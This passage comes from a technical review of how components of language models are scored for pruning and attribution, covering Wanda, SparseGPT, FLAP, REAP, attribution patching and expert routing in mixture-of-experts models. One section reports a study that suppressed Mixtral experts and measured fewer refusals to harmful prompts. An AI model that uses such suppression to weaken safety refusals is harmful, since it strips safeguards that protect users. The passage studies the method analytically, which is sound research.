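For a single weight, the score therefore equals the size of the change in the layer's output from removing it. For example, suppose an output has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 20, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 1. Pruning by weight size removes the 0.1, which changes the output by about 2, while Wanda removes the 0.5, which changes it by about 0.5. Such gaps between inputs are common in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found a few features with values about 100 times the typical size in models with roughly six billion parameters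 or more.

These pruning methods compare each weight only with others that feed the same output, and remove the same share of weights for each output. They prune from the first layer to the last and recompute the inputs after each one, so the scores for later layers reflect the changes caused by pruning earlier layers.

Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that replaces the training loss with a local objective, the squared change in the layer's output. With this objective, two of the older method's three assumptions are true. The objective is exactly quadratic in the weights, and its gradient is zero at the original weights, where the output has not changed. Its curvature with respect to Wᵢⱼ is 2‖Xⱼ‖², so the second-order formula ½·h·w² again gives Wᵢⱼ²·‖Xⱼ‖². The third assumption, that the effects of removing several weights add up, still fails when the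 inputs are correlated. SparseGPT, an earlier method, accounts for those correlations but needs more computation.

### Change in the output and change in the loss

Wei and colleagues compute both Wanda and the SNIP score |w·g|. They describe Wanda as measuring the change in a layer's immediate output and SNIP as measuring the change in the final loss.

The difference comes down to one factor. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with output i. On a single token, the gradient for the weight is xⱼ·δᵢ, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss has the size

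|Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ · δᵢ|

Wanda uses only the first two factors. The third depends on everything that happens after the layer, and finding it takes a backward pass.

All weights that feed the same output share δᵢ, so on a single token the two scores rank those weights identically unless δᵢ is zero. Over many tokens the rankings can differ, because Wanda gives more influence to tokens with larger inputs, while the loss-based score also gives more influence to tokens where output i matters more. The difference is greater between weights that feed different outputs, since Wanda does not measure how much each output affects later layers. Ranking the weights separately for each output avoids comparing weights across outputs, but it prunes useful and useless outputs equally.

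*Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients to Wanda's score, but computes them within one region of the network at a time to avoid a backward pass through the whole model. Wei and colleagues keep Wanda's formula but record inputs only on the tokens of the model's response, leaving out the prompt, because they want to find the weights that matter for answering.

### Scores for experts

The main scores for a whole expert use one or more of three quantities: whether the router selects the expert for a token, the gate weight g the expert receives, and the expert's output E.

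- Routing frequency is the share of tokens for which the router selects the expert.
- Accumulated gate weight is the sum of g over those tokens.
- The gate-weighted output norm is g·‖E‖, the size of what the expert adds to the layer's output. One can sum it over the tokens for which the router selects the expert, or average it over them.

*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* averages the router's score for an expert both over the tokens routed to it and over all tokens. If the score counts as zero for tokens not routed to the expert, the average over all tokens is the expert's accumulated gate weight divided by the total number of tokens. This also equals the expert's routing frequency times its average score over the tokens routed to it.

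The following invented example shows three experts from a larger layer, recorded on 100 tokens. For simplicity, each expert's gate weight and output norm stay the same every time it runs.

| Expert | Tokens routed to it | g | ‖E‖ | Accumulated gate weight | Sum of g·‖E‖ | Average of g·‖E‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 50 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Specialist | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
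| Near-silent | 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Each score ranks the experts in a different order. Frequency puts the near-silent expert second, and accumulated gate weight puts it first. Both versions of the gate-weighted norm put it last, but they put different experts first.

The router often selects the near-silent expert, but that expert adds almost nothing to the layer's output, so selection does not prove that an expert contributed. Herbst and colleagues therefore use g·‖E‖, rather than the gate weight alone, to find the texts on which an expert is really active.

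Selection is weak evidence for other reasons too. The router has to select k experts for every token, even if none of them contributes much. When gate weights sum to one, a high weight shows only that the router gave that expert more weight than the others it selected. Training also affects how often each expert is selected. Tseng and colleagues note that developers usually add a term to the training loss that pushes the router to use all experts equally, although actual use stays very uneven.

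Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derive the gate-weighted norm from the error that pruning causes. When someone removes expert j, the router selects a substitute i with a new gate weight, which cannot exceed the gate weight that j had. The error from the swap is therefore at most

gⱼ · (‖Eⱼ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖)

The substitute's output is unknown until it runs, and the substitute differs from token to token. REAP therefore uses only the known part of the error, gⱼ·‖Eⱼ‖, averaged over the tokens for which the router selects expert j. A low score also tends to mean a small gⱼ, which limits the unknown part. This gives only an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller if the substitute resembles the removed expert.

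Whether to sum or average depends on which tokens should count. Lasby and colleagues prefer the average because a sum can mostly reflect how often an expert runs, so pruning by it may remove specialists that are rarely needed but important when they are. In the table, the specialist has the higher average, while the busy expert has the higher sum. The argument for the sum is that removing the busy expert does more total damage, since a small loss on each of 50 tokens adds up to more than a larger loss on each of five. Tseng and colleagues derive an objective that averages over all tokens, which ranks experts in the same order as a sum. In practice, they follow REAP and divide by the number of tokens on which the experts were active, to avoid undervaluing rarely used experts.

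An average over few tokens is also unreliable, and an expert that receives no tokens has no average. *UMoE* (2026), which uses REAP to choose experts for training on a chosen subject, sets the score to zero in that case. The expert then ranks as the least important in its layer only because it received no tokens from the calibration data.

HOPE, the method of Tseng and colleagues, also accounts for how experts work together. Whenever two experts run on the same token, it records the product of their gate-weighted norms. It then searches for the set of experts to remove with the smallest total, adding up the terms for single experts and for pairs. In GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models they tested, the average pair term was a third as large as the average single-expert term. Because HOPE multiplies norms, it treats two experts as reinforcing each other even when their outputs point in opposite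 directions and partly cancel.

### The main weakness and the main strengths

Wanda and the gate-weighted norm both measure the size of a component's contribution to its layer, but they don't account for how later layers use that contribution. Suppose a layer's output has two entries, and the loss changes by 1 for each unit of the first but doesn't depend on the second. Ranking by size wrongly places a contribution of (0, 3), which has size 3 and no effect on the loss, above a contribution of (1, 0), which has size 1 and changes the loss by 1.

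To first order, a component's effect on the loss is at most the size of its contribution times the norm of the gradient at the layer's output. A component that contributes nothing therefore has no effect on the calibration data, but a large contribution doesn't guarantee an effect. This makes activation-based scores better evidence for leaving a component out than for identifying the cause of a behaviour. Even a small contribution may matter if later layers are very sensitive to it.

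An activation-based score also isn't specific to any one behaviour. When a model refuses a harmful request, the components that parse the request and identify its subject are active alongside those that produce the refusal. Separating the two groups requires a contrastive score.

An activation-based score needs no backward pass and no labels, because there is no loss to compute. With prompts, one can therefore score the components without first deciding what the right response would be.

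Activation-based scores need little memory because one can keep running totals and discard the activations. A mean and a variance take two stored numbers per neuron. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, Wanda needs one norm per input, or 4,096 numbers, whereas a gradient-based score needs a gradient for each of the 16.8 million weights. This makes the approach practical for very large models. Lasby and colleagues used it on a version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with each weight stored in four bits.

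Computing the scores is also fast. For a model with seven billion weights, Sun and colleagues computed Wanda's scores in 0.54 seconds and SparseGPT's in 203 seconds, not counting the forward passes that both require. Wanda needs little calibration data because a norm is easy to estimate. The half-pruned model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) was 7.66 with one calibration text and 7.26 with the usual 128.

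## How can we tell which of two scores is better?

Researchers compare scores with three tests. They can check whether two scores pick the same components. They can modify components and check whether a score predicted the measured effect. Or they can modify the components each score picks, with the same limit on how much they change, and weigh the intended effect against how much of the network's other performance is preserved. A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A score may predict the effect of removing any single expert but pick a bad set of ten to remove together, and two scores that pick different components may work equally well.

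### Agreement between scores

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* compares an activation-based and a gradient-based score on Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 layer-expert pairs. An expert's activation-based score is the share of its layer's selections that went to it. Its gradient-based score is the average absolute gradient over its row of router weights. The study computed both scores on ten benign and ten harmful prompts.

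On an average benign prompt, the top 151 pairs made up 80% of the total activation score, while the top 52 made up 80% of the total gradient score. For harmful prompts, the figures were 154 and 58. The scores were also concentrated at different depths. Router selections were most uneven around layers 8 to 15, while the highest gradient score on benign prompts was about 90 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

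Some of this contrast comes from scaling. The study divides each layer's activation scores by their sum, so every layer contributes equally. Each token goes to two different experts, so no expert can receive more than half of its layer's selections. The activation scores therefore need at least 52 pairs to reach 80% of the total, however unevenly the router distributes tokens, while the gradient scores have no such minimum. If the router uses all experts equally, the activation scores need 205 pairs.

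A fairer comparison is within each layer, using the number of equally scored experts that would give the same spread. For the activation scores, this number averages nearly seven out of eight. For the gradient scores, it is roughly five in most layers and about three in the last. The gradient scores are therefore more concentrated within layers too, though the difference is smaller than it appears from the counts across the whole model.

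Disagreement between two scores doesn't show which is right. Both could be wrong, or they could correctly measure different things. If two experts compute nearly the same thing, using one score may lead us to keep the first and using the other may lead us to keep the second, with equally good results. High agreement is also weak evidence that the scores are right, because they can share a flaw.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares scores by keeping eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, joining them into one ordinary feed-forward block, and training the result to imitate the original model. Three scores based on how often or how strongly the router favours an expert picked nearly identical sets, and all three led to an average accuracy of about 37%. The best score, which selects influential experts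 whose outputs differ from one another, reached about 43%. Its choices overlapped with theirs by at most 8%, close to the 6% expected between two random choices of eight from 128. Overlap measures only how similar the choices are, so judging which score is better requires the accuracy figures.

### Predicting the measured effect

A prediction test compares a score with the results of real interventions. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what activation patching would measure. In activation patching, one runs a model on two matched prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". One then repeats the first run with a single component's activation a replaced by its value a′ from the second. The effect is the change in some output M, for example the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Attribution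 patching estimates this as

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∂M/∂a

This is the first-order estimate used for pruning, with a′ in place of zero. If the activation goes from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is 0.4.

The estimates can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of connections between components, and were typically about double the measured effects. They still identified the important connections better than a slower automated search did. Estimating the size of an effect accurately is harder than identifying which effects are largest, so it matters whether a study reports numerical error, rank correlation or the share of top components found.

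*AtP* describes two ways in which attribution patching misses important components:

- Saturation, where the gradient is close to zero although a large change would matter, is common in attention. A model may put almost all its weight on one earlier token, so that small changes have no effect but a large one redirects the attention completely.
- Cancellation occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, in opposite directions. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small.

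To handle saturation, the paper's improved method recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Testing the top-ranked components with real interventions removes false positives but can't find important components that the estimate ranked near the bottom. The paper therefore adds a check that patches random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be.

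Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the function right next to the component, but the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore add the second-order term ½·h·(a′ − a)², where h is the curvature measured through the whole network. Computing this term takes one more backward pass. For larger patches, they divide the change into several steps.

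They report the error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a share of the range of measured effects. Plain attribution patching had an error of 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. On a task in which Llama-3.1-8B has to name the recipient of an object, the second-order term reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and five steps reduced it to under 4%. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced it only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction on the recipient task overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%.

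Errors of this size change which components a researcher examines. In GPT-2, one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, so anyone who tested only the top 20 by attribution patching would have missed it. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

One can also learn attribution patching's errors from data and correct for them. Zhang and colleagues found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time on exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned on separate prompts reduced the error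 in components' average effects by 75% to 79%. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different method of tracing an output back through the network. Its estimates match activation patching better than attribution patching's do, at similar speed.

A score that is accurate in one model may not be accurate in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is no better than chance. The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" changed to "right". In several layers, the estimates were close to zero while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving those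 instructions out raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25.

### When experts switch

Gradient estimates have a further weakness in MoE models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, gave 158 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. In one, two or three chosen layers, they replaced a selected expert with an unselected one at the last token of each question, and let the other layers select experts as usual. They measured the change in the gap between the logits of the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

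For 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of two or three replacements and checked how many of the five most influential combinations each method would have found.

| Method | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| First-order gradient | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Second-order estimate in five steps | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Sum of measured single effects | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| New predictor | 79.2% | 83.3% |

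The new predictor beat the second-order estimate by 15.8 points on Qwen, with a standard error of 6.5. On Gemma the lead was 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.5, so it could easily be chance.

The score in the fourth row adds up exact measurements of each single replacement, but it still misses about 31% of the most influential combinations on Qwen and 23% on Gemma. Even a perfect score for single experts would have the same problem.

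The gradient estimates fail because a derivative doesn't account for a switch of experts. Suppose that in a later layer, the lowest-ranked selected expert has a logit of 1.00 and the best unselected expert has 0.95. If a replacement in an earlier layer lowers the selected expert's logit to 0.90, the router switches to the other expert, and the answer gap may jump by, say, 0.5. Like the router derivative, the gradient contains no information about the output of an expert that hasn't run.

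Taking more steps along the path doesn't solve this, because

total change = smooth changes between switches + jumps at switches

and gradients only measure the smooth changes. Integrated gradients has the same limitation, since its scores add up to the total change only if the output doesn't jump on the way. On a subset of the combinations, Xu and colleagues raised the number of steps from 5 to 20, and the average error on Qwen stayed at 0.0569.

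They confirmed the cause by rerunning the models with expert selection in all other layers held fixed. The error of the five-step estimate fell from 0.0553 to 0.000249 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. The replacements still had over 90% of their average effect, so the estimates did not improve simply because there was less to predict. When routing was not fixed, at least one later layer changed its selection in 91.5% of combinations on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma.

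The new predictor estimates how much the switches contribute to the change in the answer gap. It records the outputs of candidate experts, including unselected ones, during one unmodified run. It then uses gradients to estimate how the later routers' logits would move, applies the selection rule to the new logits, and calculates how the answer gap would change. It repeats the calculation with the selection of experts held fixed and adds the difference between the two results to a second-order estimate.

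For now, the predictor takes more computation than the interventions it predicts. On Qwen, running all 32 combinations took 2.3 seconds, while the predictor needed 67 seconds of preparation per question and another 44 for the second-order estimates. Its advantage was much smaller in earlier tests at 16-bit precision, where it reduced the error by only 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma. The results cover only replacements at a single token. Pruning removes an expert for every token, so the predictor would need a separate test for that case.

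### The trade-off at a matched budget

Someone who wants to remove a skill from a model needs a set of components whose modification has a large target effect and does little other damage. They don't need an accurate estimate for every component. To compare two scores for this purpose, one can modify progressively more of the components each score selects and record the target effect and general loss at each step, which gives a trade-off curve for each score.

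In the following invented example, the general loss is the drop in accuracy on unrelated tasks, in percentage points.

| | Target effect at a 2-point loss | Target effect at a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score X | 40% | 60% |
| Score Y | 25% | 80% |

The curves cross, and if they are straight between these points, they meet at a loss of about 5.4 points, where both scores achieve about 49% of the target effect. X is better for someone who can accept a loss of 3 points, and Y is better for someone who can accept 8. If one study tested only the first setting and another tested only the second, they would reach opposite conclusions about which score is better, even if both sets of measurements were correct.

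Comparing two scores at the same number of modified experts can mislead. In the same example, suppose that modifying ten experts causes a 2-point loss if X picks them and a 10-point loss if Y does. With ten experts each, Y achieves a target effect of 80%, against 40% for X. But when both are limited to a 2-point loss, X achieves the larger effect.

For experts, the budget can be matched in several ways, such as by expert count or by token traffic. Suppose one score picks five experts that each process 20% of the tokens, and another picks five that each process 2%. With equal counts, blocking the first five displaces an average of one expert selection per token, while blocking the second five displaces one for every ten tokens. The first score may look powerful only because it picks busy experts. With equal traffic, we could block 50 of the second score's experts for every five of the first's.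 Equal counts suit pruning, because the memory saved depends on the number of experts removed. Equal traffic is better for testing whether a score picks special experts or only busy ones.

A fair comparison may also require taking equal numbers from each layer. In the Mixtral analysis, eight of the ten pairs with the highest gradient scores were the same for benign and harmful prompts, and all eight were in the last four layers. If one score picks mostly from late layers and another from middle layers, a difference in results may come mostly from the depth of the modification rather than from which experts each score picked within a layer. Taking equal numbers from each layer removes that difference, along with any advantage a score has in finding the right layers. Running the comparison with and without this restriction shows how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of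 layers.

A random baseline should match the score's selection in count, traffic and distribution over layers. One draw isn't enough, because a selection no better than random still has a one-in-six chance of beating all of five random draws and a one-in-twenty chance of beating all of 19. The baseline should also share everything except the selection. Kim and colleagues trained a model with the same architecture and copied attention layers as theirs, but with random weights in the feed-forward blocks. It reached 32.7%, compared with 43.4% for their best model, so they could attribute the 10.7-point difference to the selected experts.

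Repeated runs show how much of a result is noise. The Mixtral analysis also suppressed experts, choosing under each score the five most associated with benign rather than harmful prompts. Out of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 24 to 14 with the activation-based choice and from 34 to 22 with the gradient-based one. But the unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, as much as they fell with the activation-based choice. With that choice, 18 refusals became answers and 8 answers became refusals. If suppression did nothing, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With the gradient-based choice, 15 refusals became answers and 3 answers became refusals, which would occur less than 1% of the time. The paper doesn't conclude that either score is better, and without a test of five random experts one can't tell how much either selection mattered.

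The final measurement also needs data that wasn't used to choose the strength of the modification. If researchers try several strengths and keep the one that does best on the test data, part of the apparent success is luck, and a score with more settings to try benefits more from that luck. The comparison should also include all the computation each method needs, as Zhang and colleagues do when they count the exact measurements and the fitting as part of the computation for their correction.

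Finally, someone has to read the outputs, or at least classify them, because a damaged model can look successful. Kim and colleagues sorted their models' answers to 567 exam questions by type of failure. The model with random feed-forward weights made factual errors in only 2.6% of its answers, compared with 4.2% for the best model, because 79% of its answers were incoherent or stuck in a loop and stated no facts.

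### How calibration data change the ranking

The same score can produce a different ranking when the calibration data changes. Kim and colleagues tested this for their best score. Using a quarter as many texts changed about 8% of the selected experts, while replacing encyclopedia articles with code, mathematics, instructions or benchmark questions changed 22% to 30%. On average, about four of the eight experts in each layer were selected with every kind of text.

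These changes made less difference to the final model. With mathematics or benchmark questions as calibration data, accuracy was 1.0 or 1.6 points higher than with encyclopedia text. Accuracy differed by 5.7 points between the best and worst scores, so the choice of score mattered more here than the choice of text. When two scores are only a point apart, the calibration data could change which one performs better.

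For another expert-pruning method, *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) found that between 2 and 42 of the 192 experts marked for removal differed from a reference selection, depending on the number and length of the texts used.

Average accuracy can hide such shifts. *OMP-MoE* (2026) pruned half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B using 16 to 256 samples of web text, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks stayed between 61% and 63%. But with 256 samples rather than 16, accuracy was higher on a set of hard science questions (50% rather than 43%) and lower on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (68% rather than 76%). *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the calibration data strongly affected sentiment classification but had little effect on judging whether two sentences mean the same.

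Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b by choosing the experts that best reproduce each layer's original output. Beyond a small sample, more calibration data didn't consistently help. English data worked well for seven languages under moderate pruning, but when few experts remained, performance fell faster if the calibration and test languages differed. Calibrating on mathematics problems gave 41% on a mathematics benchmark and 59% on a general one, while calibrating on web text gave 39% and 62%. The unpruned model scored 37% and 56%, lower than either pruned version. Removing experts probably didn't add knowledge, so these benchmarks may partly measure something else, such as how well the model handles the answer format.

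Some scores need more data than others, so which one does better can depend on the sample size. Sun and colleagues compared Wanda with SparseGPT by pruning half the weights of LLaMA-7B, using different numbers of calibration texts. They measured perplexity, where lower is better.

| Texts | 16 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 7.27 | 7.28 | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.26 |
| SparseGPT | 7.61 | 7.36 | 7.26 | 7.20 | 7.20 |

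Wanda is better with few texts, the two are equal at 128, and SparseGPT is slightly better with more. With a single text, SparseGPT's perplexity was 10.22. Wanda's advantage with few texts makes sense because its norms are easy to estimate, whereas SparseGPT needs the correlation between every pair of inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs has more than eight million such correlations, and a text of 2,048 tokens has only half as many tokens as the layer has inputs. Curvature-based scores can also need many texts. In *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), the perplexity of a half-pruned Llama-3.2-1B on web text fell from 21.1 with 32 texts to 19.5 with 128 and 19.1 with 256.

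*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) drew ten non-overlapping calibration sets from each of five sources to separate the effect of the source from random variation between samples. If the difference between two scores' results is smaller than the variation in one score's results across such sets, the comparison hasn't shown that either score is better. Computing both scores on the same sets makes the comparison more sensitive, because an unusually difficult set then affects both.

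## Which scores let a model be pruned with the least damage?

The goal of pruning is to remove the lowest-ranked components while keeping the rest of the model working, not to change a particular behaviour. For whole experts in large language models, the best-tested scores use activations and need no backward pass. For neurons and channels, the choice of score has often mattered less than how much to remove from each layer and whether to compensate for the missing parts.

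### From gradients to activations

Early pruning scores used derivatives of the loss. Optimal Brain Damage used the curvature of the loss in 1990, and in 2016 Molchanov and colleagues applied first-order scores, which take less computation, to image networks. Researchers usually retrained the network after pruning, so even a mediocre ranking could produce a good network. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* that backward passes and retraining take too much memory and computation for models with billions of weights.

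Wanda and SparseGPT, both from 2023, need neither. Using 128 calibration texts to prune half of LLaMA-7B's weights, the two methods reached almost the same perplexity as each other, a little over 7.2. An and colleagues point out that the methods have different aims. Wanda selects weights whose removal barely changes the layer's output, much as Optimal Brain Damage selected weights whose removal barely changed the loss. SparseGPT selects weights whose removal can be offset by adjusting the remaining weights, an idea that goes back to Hassibi and Stork.

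Both methods delete scattered single weights, but ordinary hardware still stores and multiplies the resulting zeros. When An and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% with Wanda, the model took up as much memory as before and ran at the same speed, about 26 tokens per second. Removing half of the model as whole channels raised the speed to 43 tokens per second and halved the memory. But removing a channel deletes all its weights, including useful ones, so the damage is greater and compensation becomes important.

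### Folding the average into a bias

If a channel's value hardly changes between inputs, a constant can replace it. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Polyak and Wolf used this idea on image networks in 2015. They removed the channels whose output varied least over a sample of images, and this worked better than removing channels at random. They pruned the later layers more lightly because heavy pruning there greatly reduced accuracy.

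FLAP, the method of An and colleagues, applies the idea to language models in five steps:

1. Run the calibration data through the model, and record the mean and variance of every channel.
2. Multiply each channel's variance by the squared norm of its outgoing weights. This is the channel's score.
3. Standardise the scores within each layer and type of block, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, because raw scores differ greatly between layers.
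4. Remove the channels with the lowest standardised scores across the whole model.
5. Multiply each removed channel's mean by its outgoing weights, and add the results to the biases of the outputs it used to feed.

Suppose a channel takes the values 4.8, 5.2, 5 and 5 on four tokens, and feeds two outputs through weights of 0.3 and −0.2. Its mean is 5, so step 5 adds 1.5 to the first output's bias and −1 to the second's. Pruning the channel then leaves both outputs unchanged on the last two tokens, but on each of the first two, the first output is off by 0.06 and the second by 0.04.

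The average squared error, summed over both outputs, is 0.0026. FLAP's score gives the same figure by multiplying the variance, 0.02, by the squared norm of the weights, 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. (FLAP divides by one less than the number of samples when it computes the variance, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Without the correction, the mean square of 25.02 would replace the variance, and the error would be about 3.25, some 1,250 times as large.

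The procedure takes three to five minutes for LLaMA-7B on one GPU. An and colleagues compared it with two other ways of removing channels. Wanda-sp scores a channel by adding up the Wanda scores of its weights. LLM-Pruner, a 2023 method, uses gradients and normally fine-tunes the model afterwards to repair it. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia text and average accuracy on seven common-sense benchmarks. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 12.62 and an accuracy of 63.3%.

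| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity, 20% removed | Accuracy, 20% removed | Perplexity, 50% removed | Accuracy, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | 22.12 | 63.4% | 366.43 | 37.8% |
| LLM-Pruner | 19.77 | 56.8% | 112.44 | 41.6% |
| LLM-Pruner, fine-tuned | 17.37 | 60.1% | 38.12 | 49.0% |
| FLAP | 14.62 | 62.1% | 31.80 | 50.4% |

(The paper's text gives 130.97 and 39.02 for LLM-Pruner at 50%, but the methods rank in the same order.) These perplexities can't be compared with those of Wanda and SparseGPT. Even the unpruned model has a higher perplexity here than the half-pruned LLaMA-7B has in the Wanda and SparseGPT results, so the two papers must measure perplexity differently.

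FLAP clearly does best on perplexity, and at 50% pruning it beats a gradient-based method that used fine-tuning. Of the two methods without repair, the gradient-based ranking gives lower perplexity at both pruning levels, but at 20% its accuracy is more than six points below Wanda-sp's.

FLAP's lead over Wanda-sp is also weak evidence for variance as a score, because the two methods differ in their score, their use of bias correction, and how much they prune from each layer and block. An and colleagues separated these effects at 50% pruning, with bias correction in every run. With Wanda-sp's score, perplexity was 84.79 when every layer and block lost the same share, and 34.09 when the shares could vary. Replacing that score with FLAP's variance score lowered perplexity from 34.09 to 31.80. Most of the drop from 366 to 32 therefore came from the bias correction and from varying the shares.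 The score mattered more when the shares were equal. In that case the variance score gave 55.41, about 29 points lower than Wanda-sp's score.

### Variance against gradients in image models

Berisha and colleagues made a more direct comparison with gradients, though on image models. They removed half of the feed-forward neurons from DeiT-Base, an image classifier with 81.7% accuracy, and measured accuracy immediately and again after fine-tuning for ten passes over the training data.

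| Ranking | Accuracy after pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.4% | 78.9% |
| SNIP (gradient-based) | 53.2% | 80.4% |
| Variance, no correction | 26.0% | 80.6% |
| Variance, with correction | 66.4% | 81.0% |

Variance with the correction beat SNIP by 13 points, and by 12 and 15 points in two smaller versions of the model. Without the correction, variance kept half as much accuracy as SNIP, because it estimates the damage from fixing a neuron at its average rather than from zeroing it. Variance is therefore a poor score to rank by when a bias can't be added. The correction was also useful with another ranking, and accuracy was 55.2% when Berisha and colleagues used it without the variance criterion.

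Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between scores. The 13-point gap between SNIP and corrected variance shrank to 0.6 points, so the choice of score matters most when retraining isn't practical. NViT, a more elaborate method that ranks parts by an estimate of curvature, kept an accuracy of 81.1% after 50 epochs of gradual pruning, compared with 72.4% for the variance method after a single epoch. Ten epochs of fine-tuning brought both to about 82%.

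How many neurons can be removed without retraining depends on the network. Removing 20% of DeiT-Base's neurons lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing half the neurons of ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image model with more of its weights in feed-forward layers, lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 16.8%.

A theoretical result explains when variance is the right score. Fixing an activation at its mean changes it by a different amount on each input. If the first-order effects average out, the expected rise in loss is

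½ · h · variance

where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that activation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that ranking by variance is optimal if the curvature is the same for every neuron in the layer. If it isn't, the ranking can be wrong. A neuron with a variance of 1 and a curvature of 4 costs 2 to remove, and one with a variance of 3 and a curvature of 1 costs 1.5, but ranking by variance removes the first. FLAP's weight norm corrects for part of this, since it accounts for how far the layer's outputs move. How strongly the loss depends on those outputs remains unknown without a backward pass.

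### Frequency, output norm and REAP

For pruning whole experts, Lasby and colleagues compared REAP, which is an expert's average gate-weighted output norm, with routing frequency and a summed output norm. The summed norm adds up the size of an expert's output over the tokens it processes, without weighting by the gate. The table shows average accuracy on coding tests after removing half the experts without retraining, using calibration data that included code.

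| Model | Experts per layer | Unpruned | Frequency | Summed norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 29.6% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 58.0% | 30.8% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Pruning by frequency destroyed the two largest models' ability to write code, while pruning by REAP lowered their coding scores by less than two points. The number of experts seems to matter as much as the score used to rank them. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and removing four of them did heavy damage under every ranking.

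REAP's advantage is smaller or absent in other tests. Removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B left its coding accuracy within one point of the original under all three scores. At the same pruning level on Llama-4-Scout, REAP gave the lowest coding accuracy of the three, 47.3% compared with 50.8% for frequency. REAP can also preserve coding accuracy while reducing accuracy on other tasks. When it removed half of Kimi-K2's experts, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on multiple-choice questions and from 36% to 16% on tool use over several turns.

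Instead of deleting experts, one can merge similar ones by averaging their weights. Lasby and colleagues point out that a merged expert can't vary the mix of the original experts from token to token, as the router did. Suppose the router gives two experts gate weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on one token, and 0.1 and 0.3 on another. The original layer mixes their outputs 3:1 on the first token and 1:3 on the second. A merged expert uses the same mixture for both, so unless the two experts compute the same thing, it is wrong on at least one token. When they halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the merging method that did best on multiple-choice questions scored 54% on them, ahead of REAP's 50%, but it scored 36% on coding, compared with REAP's 54%.

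*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares REAP with a newer merging method, REAM, which uses REAP's score to choose which experts to merge others into. REAM keeps only the chosen expert's row of router weights and doesn't add up the gate weights, so it avoids part of the problem that Lasby and colleagues describe.

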